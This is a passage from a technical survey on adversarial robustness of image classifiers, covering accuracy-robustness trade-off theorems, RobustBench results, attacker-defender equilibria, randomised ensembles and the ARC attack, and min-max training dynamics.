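So far, robust networks have generally been less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. In Bunzel's comparison, none of 184 robust networks beat its ordinary counterpart on clean images by more than 0.4 percentage points. But the gap has shrunk, with the average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rising from 60.25% for those published in 2020 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. A persistent gap is consistent with the theorem, but it would also appear if robust classifiers with full accuracy existed and nobody had yet found out how to train them.

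For linear regression, Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, work out the whole trade-off curve. The inputs are Gaussian, the true rule is $y = \theta_0^\top x$ plus noise of variance σ², and the attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε. The worst attack on a predictor $\theta^\top x$ adds $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2$ to the size of its error. If $R = \sigma^2 + \|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2$ is the expected squared error on clean inputs, the expected squared error under attack is

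$$R + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2\sqrt{R} + \varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_2^2 .$$

The best trade-offs between clean error and error under attack all have the form θ = cθ₀, where θ₀ is the true rule and c is between 0 and 1. If θ₀ has length 1, σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the true rule has an error of 1 on clean inputs and 2.05 under attack. Shrinking it to c = 0.52 cuts the error under attack to 1.76, the lowest possible, but raises the clean error to 1.23.

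With limited data, adversarial training can lower clean error instead of raising it. Javanmard and colleagues find that this happens with a small or moderate budget when there are fewer examples than parameters. With ten examples per parameter, clean error soon rises as the budget grows. Tsipras and colleagues had already seen this pattern in neural networks. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy with few training images, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it with the full datasets. The linear theory came later, so it explains this pattern rather than predicting it.

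Both models have the questionable feature that an attack can change the correct answer while the loss still uses the old one. In the regression problem, moving the input changes the correct answer $\theta_0^\top x$, so even the true rule is penalized. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) similarly argues that the attack in the model of Tsipras and colleagues does not produce proper adversarial examples. In a version with one weak feature, p = 0.9 and η = 3, the attack turns the input (−1, 3) from class +1 into (−1, −3), which almost certainly belongs to class −1, so a classifier is right to change its answer. Whether the conflict is unavoidable for images thus depends on whether perturbations within the budget can change an image's true class.

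Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on standard image datasets. They measured the distance between each training image and the nearest one from another class, in the l-infinity norm with pixel values from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10 the smallest distance was 0.212, well above the usual perturbation budget of 0.031. Three other image datasets were also well separated, after the researchers removed a handful of duplicate or very noisy images from two of them.

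If the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is both accurate and robust. An input moved by less than r is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other class. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the budget. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the data.

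The measurement doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because data from the model of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the attacker needs a budget of 0.06. Two inputs from opposite classes differ in each weak feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the l-infinity distance is the largest of these 10,000 differences. In a sample of 50,000 inputs, the closest pair from opposite classes would typically be more than 4 apart. The sample would look far better separated than CIFAR-10, yet the trade-off is provable for this model. Yang and colleagues point out that the model's distribution isn't separated, which is true of the full distribution but wouldn't be visible in a sample. They also acknowledge that their measurements concern finite datasets and don't guarantee perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution.

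Bartoldson and colleagues found that people reject the labels of some perturbed CIFAR-10 images, which is also direct evidence that the classes are not fully separated. Some conflict is therefore probably unavoidable at this perturbation budget, but it can't account for the whole shortfall in networks' robust accuracy.

The experiments by Yang and colleagues are better evidence that training is partly responsible. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of its training images correctly under attack but only 43.5% of test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, helped some methods, including TRADES, which penalises changes in the output when the input is perturbed within the budget. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES-trained network from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy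 from 54.37% to 62.41%. It barely changed the robust accuracy of standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

In the networks Yang and colleagues trained, the methods that produced the smoothest outputs had the largest gaps between training and test accuracy. Linear theory would suggest the opposite, because limiting how quickly a linear classifier's output changes with its input gives a larger margin and better performance on new data when the data are well separated.

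### The need for more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) offers an explanation for such gaps. Its data have d features and two classes centred at θ and −θ, where θ has length √d. Each feature has Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma = c\,d^{1/4}$ for a small constant c.

One labelled example (x, y) is enough for a linear classifier with weights w = yx to reach high clean accuracy. On a new input, the average margin is about d, and the noise gives it a standard deviation of about $\sigma^2\sqrt d = c^2 d$. The average is therefore about 1/c² standard deviations above zero in any dimension.

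An l-infinity attack lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Most of this norm comes from the noise in the single training example, so the loss is about 0.8εσd. For a fixed budget and a large enough d, that exceeds the margin. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, and the margin survives once n is larger than roughly ε²σ². Since σ² is proportional to √d, the number of examples needed grows as

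$$n \sim \varepsilon^2\sqrt d .$$

Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, even a non-linear method has a robust error close to 50%.

They also found a case where non-linearity removes the problem. If every feature is +1 or −1, a linear classifier again needs many more examples for robustness than for clean accuracy. A classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of the two values needs no extra examples, because a small perturbation never changes the rounded values. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and adding a rounding step to MNIST networks sharply reduced the number of images they needed for robustness. A lower bound proved only for linear classifiers can therefore be badly wrong for a network with one simple non-linear step.

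When the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47%, Schmidt and colleagues suggested that the dataset might be too small to train a standard network robustly. Later results support their prediction that more images help. RobustBench includes five CIFAR-10 networks that share the WideResNet-28-10 architecture but were trained with different extra images.

| Year | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
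|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2021 | 1 million generated | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| 2023 | 20 million generated | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 2024 | 20 million generated | 92.16% | 67.73% |

The training methods differ too, so the images don't explain all of the improvement. The method in the last row allows a closer comparison. Without extra images, it reached only 57.09% on a somewhat deeper network of the same width. No network on the list exceeds 58.09% without extra images.

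The 2023 network did better with 20 million images from an improved generator than the 2021 network did with 100 million, so the number of images is not the only thing that matters. Generated images also complicate the link to the theorem. RobustBench marks these networks as using no extra data. If a generator learned only from the original 50,000 training images, then training the generator and then the classifier is a single learning algorithm applied to those images, and the lower bound covers every such algorithm. In that case, the gains show that earlier methods had failed to use all the information in CIFAR-10, and that the dataset was large enough for much higher robust accuracy than Schmidt and colleagues saw in 2018.

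Progress on the benchmark has since slowed. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10, with 73.71% robust accuracy, and Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best robust accuracy is 42.66%. For ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, Bunzel reports that the top model has 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% clean accuracy. The robust accuracy may be too high because the model uses MeanSparse, an operation added to a network after training, and attacks adapted to MeanSparse lowered the scores of similar models by two to three points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

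### Exact theory for models with more parameters

Linear regression ties the number of parameters to the number of input features, so it can't show what happens when a network grows and its inputs stay the same. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, separate the two with a random-features model,

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\theta_j\,s(w_j^\top x),$$

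where s is a non-linear function. This is a two-layer network whose first-layer weights $w_j$ are random and stay fixed, so training adjusts only the N output weights. The inputs are Gaussian, the true rule is linear, and the attack has limited Euclidean length. As the number of inputs, examples and units grow in proportion, Hassani and Javanmard obtain an exact formula for the error under attack. Simulations with 100 inputs and 300 examples match it closely.

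Without an attacker, the error is lowest when N is far larger than the number of examples, but under attack, adding units beyond some point usually makes the model less robust. For strong attacks (ε ≥ 1 when the true rule has length 1), the adversarially trained model has a higher error than a model that always predicts zero, at every size plotted.

The deep networks listed on RobustBench show no sign of the predicted harm. The list includes seven methods that researchers used to train CIFAR-10 networks of more than one size without extra real images. In all seven, the larger network has higher robust accuracy, by 0.3 to 7 percentage points. One method, which used 100 million generated images, reached 58.50% on a small residual network, 63.38% on WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% on WideResNet-70-16. The list could overstate the benefit of size, because researchers may be less likely to submit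 a large network that does worse than a small one.

Several differences could explain the failure. The true rule in the random-features model is linear, so extra units have nothing useful to represent, whereas recognising an object in a photograph takes a complicated function. The proof shows that the model behaves like a linear one with Gaussian features because its first layer never learns. The formula also describes a model that minimises the training loss exactly, whereas Yang and colleagues cite evidence that stopping training early reduces overfitting in deep networks.

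Other theory had suggested the opposite. Hassani and Javanmard discuss a result by Bubeck and co-authors that a model with N parameters can fit n noisy examples in d dimensions only if its output somewhere changes at a rate of at least order $\sqrt{nd/N}$, so more parameters permit a smoother fit. The two results are compatible because Bubeck and co-authors describe what a large model could do, while Hassani and Javanmard describe what a particular training procedure produces.

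In the most recent of these analyses, *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) studies stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once and computes the exact worst-case perturbation before every step. The model's output depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs, as in least squares or logistic regression, and the data come from two Gaussian classes. As the number of inputs grows, the error under attack follows a predictable curve over the course of training, which Sabelli obtains from a system of differential equations.

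For least squares under attack with a single Gaussian class, Sabelli proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the minimiser, even when the labels contain no noise. Ordinary least squares without noise does have such learning rates, because every example's gradient is zero at the solution and the steps shrink as the weights approach it. Under attack, individual examples still have a positive loss at the minimiser, and each keeps moving the weights away from it. Deep adversarial training is known to be sensitive to the learning rate, which fits this result, but Sabelli doesn't test the theory on deep networks.

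The five analyses cover the following cases.

| Analysis | Model | Data | Attack norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | Any classifier | One strong feature and many weak Gaussian ones | l-infinity |
| Schmidt and colleagues | Any classifier for Gaussian data; linear classifiers for binary data | Two classes with opposite centres | l-infinity |
| Javanmard and colleagues | Linear regression | Gaussian inputs, linear true rule | Euclidean |
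| Hassani and Javanmard | Two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer | Gaussian inputs, linear true rule | Euclidean |
| Sabelli | Models that use one weighted sum of the inputs | Two Gaussian classes | Euclidean |

### Which predictions transferred

The predictions that held up for deep networks concern the direction of an effect: greater robustness comes with lower clean accuracy, and more training images make networks more robust. Both come from theorems that limit every possible classifier on a given kind of data, so the limits apply to deep networks as well as linear ones. The predictions can still fail if the data differ from what the theorems assume, and the dispute over CIFAR-10 is about whether they do. None of the theorems predicted how large the effects would be.

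The predictions that failed depended on a limitation of the simple model. A linear classifier can't round its inputs, and a random-features model can't change its first layer. Deep networks can do both, and the harm predicted from binary features or extra parameters disappeared.

Judging by these cases, the equilibrium results for the SLAR game are less likely than the accuracy trade-off to extend to deep networks, because the equilibrium proofs require a linear classifier as well as a particular kind of data. But there are only a few cases, and a result can hold for deep networks even when its original proof does not.

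## Proofs that an equilibrium exists for richer classifiers

The equilibrium of the SLAR game is derived from the formula for the worst attack on a linear classifier. Proofs for richer classifiers have no such formula and instead use general facts about averages, convex sets and continuous functions. They therefore cover deep networks too, but provide much less information about the classifier at equilibrium.

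### Unrestricted classifiers and an attacker who pays

*Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) studies a two-class game in which the defender can use the sign of any continuous function as a classifier and the attacker can move each input by up to ε. Any input can belong to either class, and the payoff is the error rate.

This game can have a pure equilibrium if the attacker faces no penalty for perturbing inputs. Suppose the inputs are single numbers and the two classes form identical bell curves around −1 and +1, so that the best classifier splits the line at zero. An attacker that can move each input by at most ε, where ε is less than 1, moves every input the full ε towards the other class. The curves move closer together but stay mirror images around zero, so splitting at zero is still the best response. The attacker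 can't do better either, because it has already moved every input as far as it can in the harmful direction.

Pinot and colleagues consider this equilibrium trivial, because the attacker alters even inputs that no allowed perturbation could turn into errors. They therefore penalize the attacker by either λ for each altered input or λ times the distance the input is moved, with λ between 0 and 1. They prove that the game has no pure equilibrium under either penalty.

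An attacker penalized for altering inputs changes only those it can turn from right to wrong. In the strip within ε of the decision boundary where the classifier predicts +1, those are the inputs of class +1, and the attacker moves all of them to the boundary or across it. It leaves the inputs of class −1 where they are because the classifier already gets them wrong. The strip now holds only class −1, so the defender does better by predicting −1 there. A classifier with a boundary is therefore never a best response to the best attack on it. The argument doesn't cover a classifier without a boundary. If one class is so common that always predicting it is optimal on clean data, a classifier that does so is in equilibrium with an attacker who does nothing.

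None of this contradicts the SLAR theorem, because the SLAR attacker faces no penalty for perturbing inputs. The SLAR equilibrium depends on the attacker shifting non-robust features, even though the defender gives them no weight and the shifts don't affect the loss. In the earlier one-feature game, with an average of 0.01 and a budget of 0.02, a fixed penalty of less than 0.02 for each altered input leaves no pure equilibrium. If the defender's weight is 0, the attacker leaves the inputs alone, and the defender switches to a weight of 1. If the weight is 1, a full attack raises the loss by 0.02, which is more than the penalty, so the attacker attacks and the defender switches to −1.

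With a penalty of c per unit of distance, where c is below 1, an equilibrium still exists, but its classifier gives some weight to a non-robust feature. When that weight is exactly c, the attacker's gain from any harmful shift equals the penalty, so it is willing to shift the feature by (1 − c)/100. The defender's best response to that shift is a weight of c. The hinge loss makes this equilibrium possible because it rises in proportion to the shift, whereas the error count jumps.

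Pinot and colleagues also prove that randomising helps the defender when the attacker incurs a penalty λ for each altered input. For any classifier h₁, let h₂ be the best response to the best attack on h₁. Using h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise does better in the worst case than using h₁ alone whenever α exceeds both λ and 1 − λ.

Suppose λ = 0.4 and α = 0.7, and h₂ differs from h₁ only by reversing its predictions within ε of the boundary. Against h₁ alone, the attacker gained 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 from each correctly classified input in that region. Against the mixture, the same attack fools only h₁ and gains 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, the same as leaving the input for h₂ to misclassify. Inputs slightly further from the boundary become vulnerable because a perturbation can move them to where h₂ is wrong, but that attack would gain 0.3 and incur a penalty of 0.4.

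This last step requires the penalty on perturbations. The range of α that satisfies α > 1 − λ vanishes as λ shrinks to zero, so the theorem does not apply to attackers who perturb inputs without penalty. This includes all the attackers in standard image benchmarks.

### Letting both players randomise

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) returns to the free attacker and lets both players randomise. The defender picks a probability distribution over classifiers, and the attacker may move each input to a random point within the budget. The payoff is averaged over both players' random choices, so it is linear in each player's distribution, however complicated the networks are. The attacker's possible distributions also form a convex and compact set (compactness is the counterpart of "closed and bounded" for sets of ordinary numbers).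 Under these conditions, Meunier and colleagues prove that min max equals max min.

Their theorem covers neural networks with continuous activation functions and allows the error count as the loss. The attacker always has an optimal strategy. The defender is sure to have one if the set of weights is compact and the loss cannot jump upwards at the limit of a sequence of weights. Cross-entropy with bounded weights meets this condition, but the error count does not, because a sequence of correct predictions with shrinking margins can end in a tie, which counts as an error. For the error count, the theorem guarantees only approximate equilibria, though to any desired accuracy.

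If the loss is convex in the weights, as it is for a linear classifier with the hinge loss, the defender doesn't need to randomise. By Jensen's inequality, averaging the weights of all the classifiers in a mixture gives a single classifier that does at least as well against every attack. Meunier and colleagues prove that min max then equals max min for single classifiers too. This requires neither independent features nor symmetric classes, so an equilibrium with a single linear classifier exists under much broader conditions than those of the SLAR theorem, although the attacker may have to randomise. The argument doesn't extend to deep networks, because averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one.

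An example with three classes shows how much randomising can matter. Three inputs, one each from classes A, B and C, lie in clockwise order at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2ε, and each has probability 1/3. The attacker can move any two inputs to the midpoint between them, and no other point is within reach of more than one class.

A single classifier must choose one label for each midpoint, and any choice lets the attacker fool it on at least one of the two neighbouring classes. These errors can't all fall on one class, because the attacker can use the midpoint between the other two classes to fool the classifier on one of them. The attacker can therefore fool it on at least two of the three classes, so its error under attack is at least 2/3.

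A clockwise classifier labels each midpoint with the class at its clockwise end, and an anticlockwise classifier uses the class at the other end. The attacker can fool either one on every input. For example, moving all three inputs clockwise fools the clockwise classifier every time, but the anticlockwise classifier labels all the moved inputs correctly. A defender who picks between the two classifiers at random has an error of 1/2, which is lower than any single classifier can achieve.

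The attacker also benefits from randomising. If it must fix its perturbations, the best it can do is send two inputs to the same midpoint, which guarantees an error of only 1/3. If it instead moves each input clockwise or anticlockwise with equal probability, an input at any midpoint is equally likely to have come from either neighbour, so every classifier has an error of at least 1/2. Fixed choices leave a gap between 1/3 and 2/3, which closes at 1/2 when both sides randomise.

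With only two classes, a free attacker and no restriction on the classifier, the defender does not need to randomise. For example, an equal mixture of two classifiers can be replaced by at least one of two single classifiers without doing worse. The strict one predicts +1 only when both originals do, and the lenient one predicts +1 when either does.

- If the attacker can reach a point where both originals are wrong, the mixture has an error of 1, and the strict and lenient classifiers are both wrong too.
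- If it can only reach a point where one original is wrong, the mixture has an error of 1/2. The strict classifier is wrong and the lenient one is right.

For inputs of class −1, the strict and lenient classifiers swap roles. The mixture's error is therefore always the average of their errors, so one of them must do at least as well as the mixture. A similar argument works for any other mixture.

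This undercuts the example Meunier and colleagues use to motivate randomising. They mix two classifiers that each have an error of 1 under attack, and the mixture has an error of 3/4. But the two classifiers never both predict +1 for the same input, so the strict classifier always predicts −1 and has an error of 1/2.

So a mixture can outperform every individual classifier against a free attacker only if there are at least three classes or the defender is restricted to a family of classifiers. Both conditions hold for a network of fixed size on CIFAR-10, so the theory does not rule out that randomising helps there.

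### Randomised ensembles of deep networks

Pinot and colleagues tested the idea with boosted adversarial training (BAT). They trained one network adversarially, generated adversarial examples against it, and trained a second network on those examples with standard training. For each prediction, they used the second network with a probability of 20% and the first otherwise. On CIFAR-10, with the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, they reported a robust accuracy of 55% for this ensemble and 42% for the adversarially trained network alone. Clean accuracy was 80% for the ensemble and 83% for the single network.

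*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the gain came from a weakness in the attack. Pinot and colleagues had used a version of PGD that follows the gradient of the two networks' average loss. Suppose two linear classifiers have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), both have a margin of 0.9 on some input, and the attacker may move the input a Euclidean distance of 1. Moving it along one axis can lower one margin to −0.1 and fool that classifier. But the average cross-entropy is highest when the attacker divides the movement equally between the axes. This lowers each margin by 0.71, to 0.19, and neither classifier makes an error.

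Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack called ARC to avoid this. It goes through the networks one at a time, starting with the most probable, and estimates the shortest step across each network's decision boundary. It adds that step to the perturbation only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. They prove that, for linear classifiers, ARC finds a harmful perturbation if one exists and every member classifies the input correctly. PGD on the average loss has no such guarantee.

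They then trained BAT ensembles with five network architectures on CIFAR-10. The table shows robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

| Architecture | Single network, PGD | BAT ensemble, PGD on average loss | BAT ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
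| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

For ResNet-20, the ensemble's apparent gain of 15 points became a loss of 5. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ensembles, since they faced ARC while the single networks faced PGD. But when Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the mixing probability and used ARC throughout, robust accuracy was highest with all the probability on the adversarially trained network.

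A follow-up by Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, gives the exact condition under which mixing two classifiers helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be their error rates under attack. Let p be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but cannot fool both with the same perturbation. A mixture beats the better classifier if and only if

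$$p > |\eta_1-\eta_2| .$$

The best mixture then uses each classifier half the time, and its error is ½(η₁ + η₂ − p). In the triangle example all three quantities are 1, so the error is 1/2. If two classifiers have errors of 0.50 and 0.55 and p is 0.2, the mixture's error is 0.425. If p is only 0.04, an equal mixture has an error of 0.505, so the defender should use the better classifier alone.

Dbouk and Shanbhag note that the second network in BAT has no robustness of its own. That alone is enough to rule out the original 55%. The attacker can fool the first network on 58% of the images, each time with a probability of 0.8 that the defender uses it, and can fool the second network on the other 42%. The expected error is at least

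$$0.58\times 0.8 + 0.42\times 0.2 = 0.548,$$

so the ensemble's robust accuracy cannot exceed 45.2%.

Mixing can still bring smaller gains. In the same paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag propose BARRE, which trains each new network on attacks against the whole ensemble. Under ARC, an ensemble of five ResNet-20 networks reached 47.35% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 41.99% for one network. Four ResNet-18 networks reached 52.13%, compared with 48.72%. Ensembles of the same sizes whose members were adversarially trained separately reached 45.77% and 51.43%, so much of the improvement doesn't depend on the new training method.

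It doesn't seem to depend on randomness either. A conventional ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks, which averages their outputs, reached 52.15%. Randomising does save computation, because each prediction uses one network instead of four.

These ensembles are also far from the theoretical limit. If five networks each had an error of 58% and the attacker could never fool two of them at once, an equal mixture could reduce the error to 11.6%. The ensemble of five ResNet-20 networks had an error of about 53%, so a perturbation that fools one network often fools others too.

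### A fixed classifier with a locally flat boundary

Pal and Vidal, in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, prove that two familiar methods form an equilibrium, but in a different game. The classifier f is fixed, and both players add a vector of Euclidean length at most ε to the input. The attacker can choose a different vector for each input. The defender, who doesn't know the original input, must use the same vector v for every input or draw v from a single distribution. Pal and Vidal also assume that the decision boundary is flat within 2ε of each input, so they can replace f with a linear approximation there.

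At equilibrium, the attacker uses the Euclidean version of the fast gradient attack, a full step of length ε in the direction that most reduces the margin. In a linear model the effects of the two vectors simply add up, so this step is the best one whatever the defender does. Given that attack, the defender's vector v rescues an input x with label y exactly when

$$|f(x)| + y\,\nabla f(x)^\top v \;\ge\; \varepsilon\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_2 .$$

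The defender draws v at random from the vectors that rescue the largest share of inputs. Pal and Vidal call this randomised smoothing, although the usual method of that name adds Gaussian noise regardless of the classifier. They note that a single vector from this set works equally well, so neither player needs to randomise.

An equilibrium of this kind can have poor accuracy. Let f(x) = x, with 60% of the inputs at 0.5 and 40% at −0.5, and let ε = 1. The attack alone makes the classifier misclassify every input. Adding v = 0.8 corrects the predictions for the inputs at 0.5, but the classifier now predicts +1 for every attacked input, so the equilibrium accuracy is 60%, the share of the larger class.

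The assumption of a flat boundary is also a strong one for ReLU networks. Their boundaries consist of flat pieces, and the assumption excludes every input within 2ε of a place where pieces meet. Pal and Vidal argue that the assumption is reasonable because these places have measure zero, but the excluded region around them has positive volume. For example, the points within 2ε of a straight line across a unit square cover an area of about 4ε, even though the line itself has no area.

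The same problem seems to affect their experiments. They trained small convolutional networks on all 45 pairs of MNIST digits and measured the accuracy of the linearised models, which averaged 53.3% under the fast gradient attack and 71.9% under PGD. If the networks were linear within the budget, PGD would move in the same direction at every step and, with enough steps, reach the same perturbation as the fast gradient attack. The gap of almost 19 points suggests that they were not linear. With the defence, accuracy rose to 71.2% and 94.0% respectively, but these figures are also for the linearised models, not the networks themselves.

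### Networks of a fixed size

*Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (Gao, Liu and Yu, 2022) avoids randomising by letting the defender move first. The defender chooses weights between −E and E for a network with a given width and depth. The attacker then chooses the worst perturbation for every input. The paper proves that this game has a Stackelberg equilibrium and that the defender's equilibrium network solves the standard min-max objective.

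The proof uses the conditions that Jin and colleagues named: a continuous payoff and closed, bounded sets of choices. A small change in the weights changes the network's output by at most a fixed multiple of that change, whatever the input and perturbation. The worst-case loss is therefore continuous in the weights and has a minimum within the bound on the weights.

Without the bound E, the loss may have no minimum. If a network classifies every input correctly under every allowed attack, doubling the weights and biases of its last layer doubles all the margins and lowers the cross-entropy. Repeated doubling therefore brings the loss closer to zero without reaching it. The bound ensures that a minimum exists, but the best weights may lie at the bound and depend on E.

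Gao et al. and Pinot et al. ask almost the same question, whether some classifier is optimally robust against every attack. They reach opposite answers because Gao et al. look for a Stackelberg equilibrium, while Pinot et al. look for a pure Nash equilibrium.

Gao and colleagues also make a stronger claim, based on the margin loss. If $z_l$ is the network's score for class l, this loss is

$$\max_{l\ne y} z_l - z_y .$$

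The loss is negative when the correct class has the highest score and positive when another class does. An attacker who maximises it therefore causes an error whenever one is possible, which avoids the problem with cross-entropy that Robey and colleagues identified. According to Gao and colleagues, the equilibrium network under this loss has the highest robust accuracy of all networks with the same structure.

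That can't be true in general, because the defender minimises the average margin loss, and large margins on some inputs can make up for errors on others. Suppose 40% of the inputs are at x = 1 with label +1, 60% are at x = 0.6 with label −1, and the budget is 0.05. The classifier is the sign of wx + b, with w and b between −2 and 2. Its average margin loss under attack is

$$-0.04\,w + 0.2\,b + 0.05\,|w| ,$$

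which is lowest at w = 0 and b = −2. This classifier always predicts −1 and has a robust accuracy of 60%, while w = 1 and b = −0.8 would give 100%. The margin loss gives the attacker the right target but not the defender.

Gao and colleagues compare three games on a finite dataset: one in which the defender moves first, one in which the attacker moves first, and one in which both move at once and may randomise. They state that the equilibrium payoff is highest when the defender moves first, lower when the attacker does, and lowest in the simultaneous game. The order of the first two follows from the rule that max min never exceeds min max. Ranking the simultaneous game lowest looks wrong if all three games use the same payoff and the same basic choices.

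A fixed attack is a special case of a randomised one, so an attacker who may randomise can guarantee at least as high a payoff as one who commits to a fixed attack. Likewise, a defender who may randomise can keep the payoff at or below what a fixed classifier allows. The value of the simultaneous game should therefore lie between the values of the games in which the attacker or the defender moves first. In the triangle example, the value is 1/3 when the attacker moves first, 1/2 in the simultaneous game and 2/3 when the defender moves first.

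### Replacing a mixture with one larger network

People who train networks in competitive games usually end up with one network per player, not a mixture of networks. Gidel and colleagues try to explain why this can work. They consider games with hidden convexity, in which the payoff is convex-concave in the functions or distributions that the networks compute, but not in their weights. Their proof has three steps.

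1. They allow each player to use averages of the functions or distributions that its networks can produce. These averages form a convex set, and the game has an equilibrium there.
2. They show that an average of fairly few networks comes close to this equilibrium.
3. They build a single larger network that computes the average. For functions this is straightforward, because placing K networks side by side and averaging their outputs gives one network K times as wide.

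The result is an approximate limited-capacity equilibrium. Each player has a single network, and neither can gain more than a small amount by switching to a network of the original, smaller size.

The informal version of the theorem requires a bilinear payoff, meaning linear in each player's function or distribution when the other's is fixed. Gidel and colleagues apply the theorem to a type of image generator called a Wasserstein GAN, to StarCraft II and to the military allocation game Colonel Blotto, but not to adversarial examples.

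The adversarial-example game meets half of the requirement. The payoff is linear in the attacker's strategy if the attacker chooses a distribution over perturbed inputs, as in the theorem of Meunier and colleagues. But cross-entropy is convex, not linear, in the defender's function. With two classes, for example, margins of 0 and 4 give an average cross-entropy of 0.36, while their average margin of 2 gives a cross-entropy of 0.13.

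Cross-entropy is convex in a network's output, so averaging the outputs of the networks in a mixture produces a single function whose cross-entropy is no higher than the mixture's under any attack. A wide enough network can therefore come arbitrarily close to the worst-case loss of the best mixture of smaller networks, or improve on it. If the defender may use any average of networks, the payoff is convex in the defender's function and linear in the attacker's distribution. Min max then equals max min by Sion's theorem, and only the attacker has to randomise.

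This is probably the closest that existence theory comes to adversarial training in practice, but some differences remain. The argument doesn't limit how wide the defender's network may have to be, and fixing a larger width doesn't help, because an average of networks of that width may require a still wider one. The attacker also needs a well-chosen distribution over perturbations, whereas PGD returns one perturbation per run. Finally, the guarantee applies to cross-entropy, not to the error rate. Dbouk and Shanbhag show that an ensemble that averages its members' outputs can have a higher error rate under attack than its worst member, which can't happen when the defender picks a member at random.

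### Robustness and reachability

None of these theorems puts a useful limit on the error at equilibrium, since they hold even for datasets on which every classifier does badly. They also don't identify the features the equilibrium classifier uses. In a mixed equilibrium, the individual classifiers may have no robustness. For example, the clockwise and anticlockwise classifiers each have a robust accuracy of 0%, but choosing randomly between them gives 50%.

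Unlike in the SLAR game, the equilibrium classifier also need not be unique. Gao and colleagues show that, on a finite dataset, the weights that give the highest robust accuracy form an open region of the weight space. Infinitely many networks therefore share that robust accuracy but can differ in clean accuracy.

An existence proof based on compactness doesn't provide a way to find the equilibrium either. In the triangle game, alternating best response can cycle forever between the clockwise and anticlockwise classifiers, just as it can cycle in the ImageNet game. If it does, the final classifier has 0% robust accuracy no matter when training stops. A defender who kept both classifiers and chose between them at random would be playing the equilibrium strategy.

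Some algorithms train a mixture. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that an idealised, continuous-time version of its method converges to a mixed equilibrium. The algorithm run on CIFAR-10 approximates this version with discrete steps and a small number of networks.

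## Proofs that training reaches an equilibrium, and proofs that it can be intractable

Take a game in which one player chooses a number x to minimise xy and the other chooses y to maximise it. The payoff is convex-concave, and x = y = 0 is an equilibrium because neither player can change the payoff alone. Gradient training can still fail to find it. If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same moment, they move to

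$$x' = x-\eta y,\qquad y' = y+\eta x .$$

With η = 0.5 and a start at (1, 1), the iterates move to (0.5, 1.5), then (−0.25, 1.75), then (−1.125, 1.625). Their squared distance from the equilibrium rises from 2 to 2.5, 3.125 and 3.906. Every step multiplies it by 1 + η², so a smaller η slows the outward spiral but never reverses it. The cycle in the SLAR game instead arises when the defender refits fully against each attack.

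Taking turns stops the growth but doesn't produce convergence. If the second player responds to the new x, the players move from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1.25), then (−0.125, 1.188), then (−0.719, 0.828). The quantity x² + y² − ηxy stays at 1.5 throughout, so the players move around the equilibrium on an ellipse.

Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, doesn't solve the problem either. It averages past gradients and adapts the step size for each parameter, but Feng, Ou and Wang (2026) prove in *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games* that it diverges whatever its settings when both players use it on a bilinear payoff such as xy.

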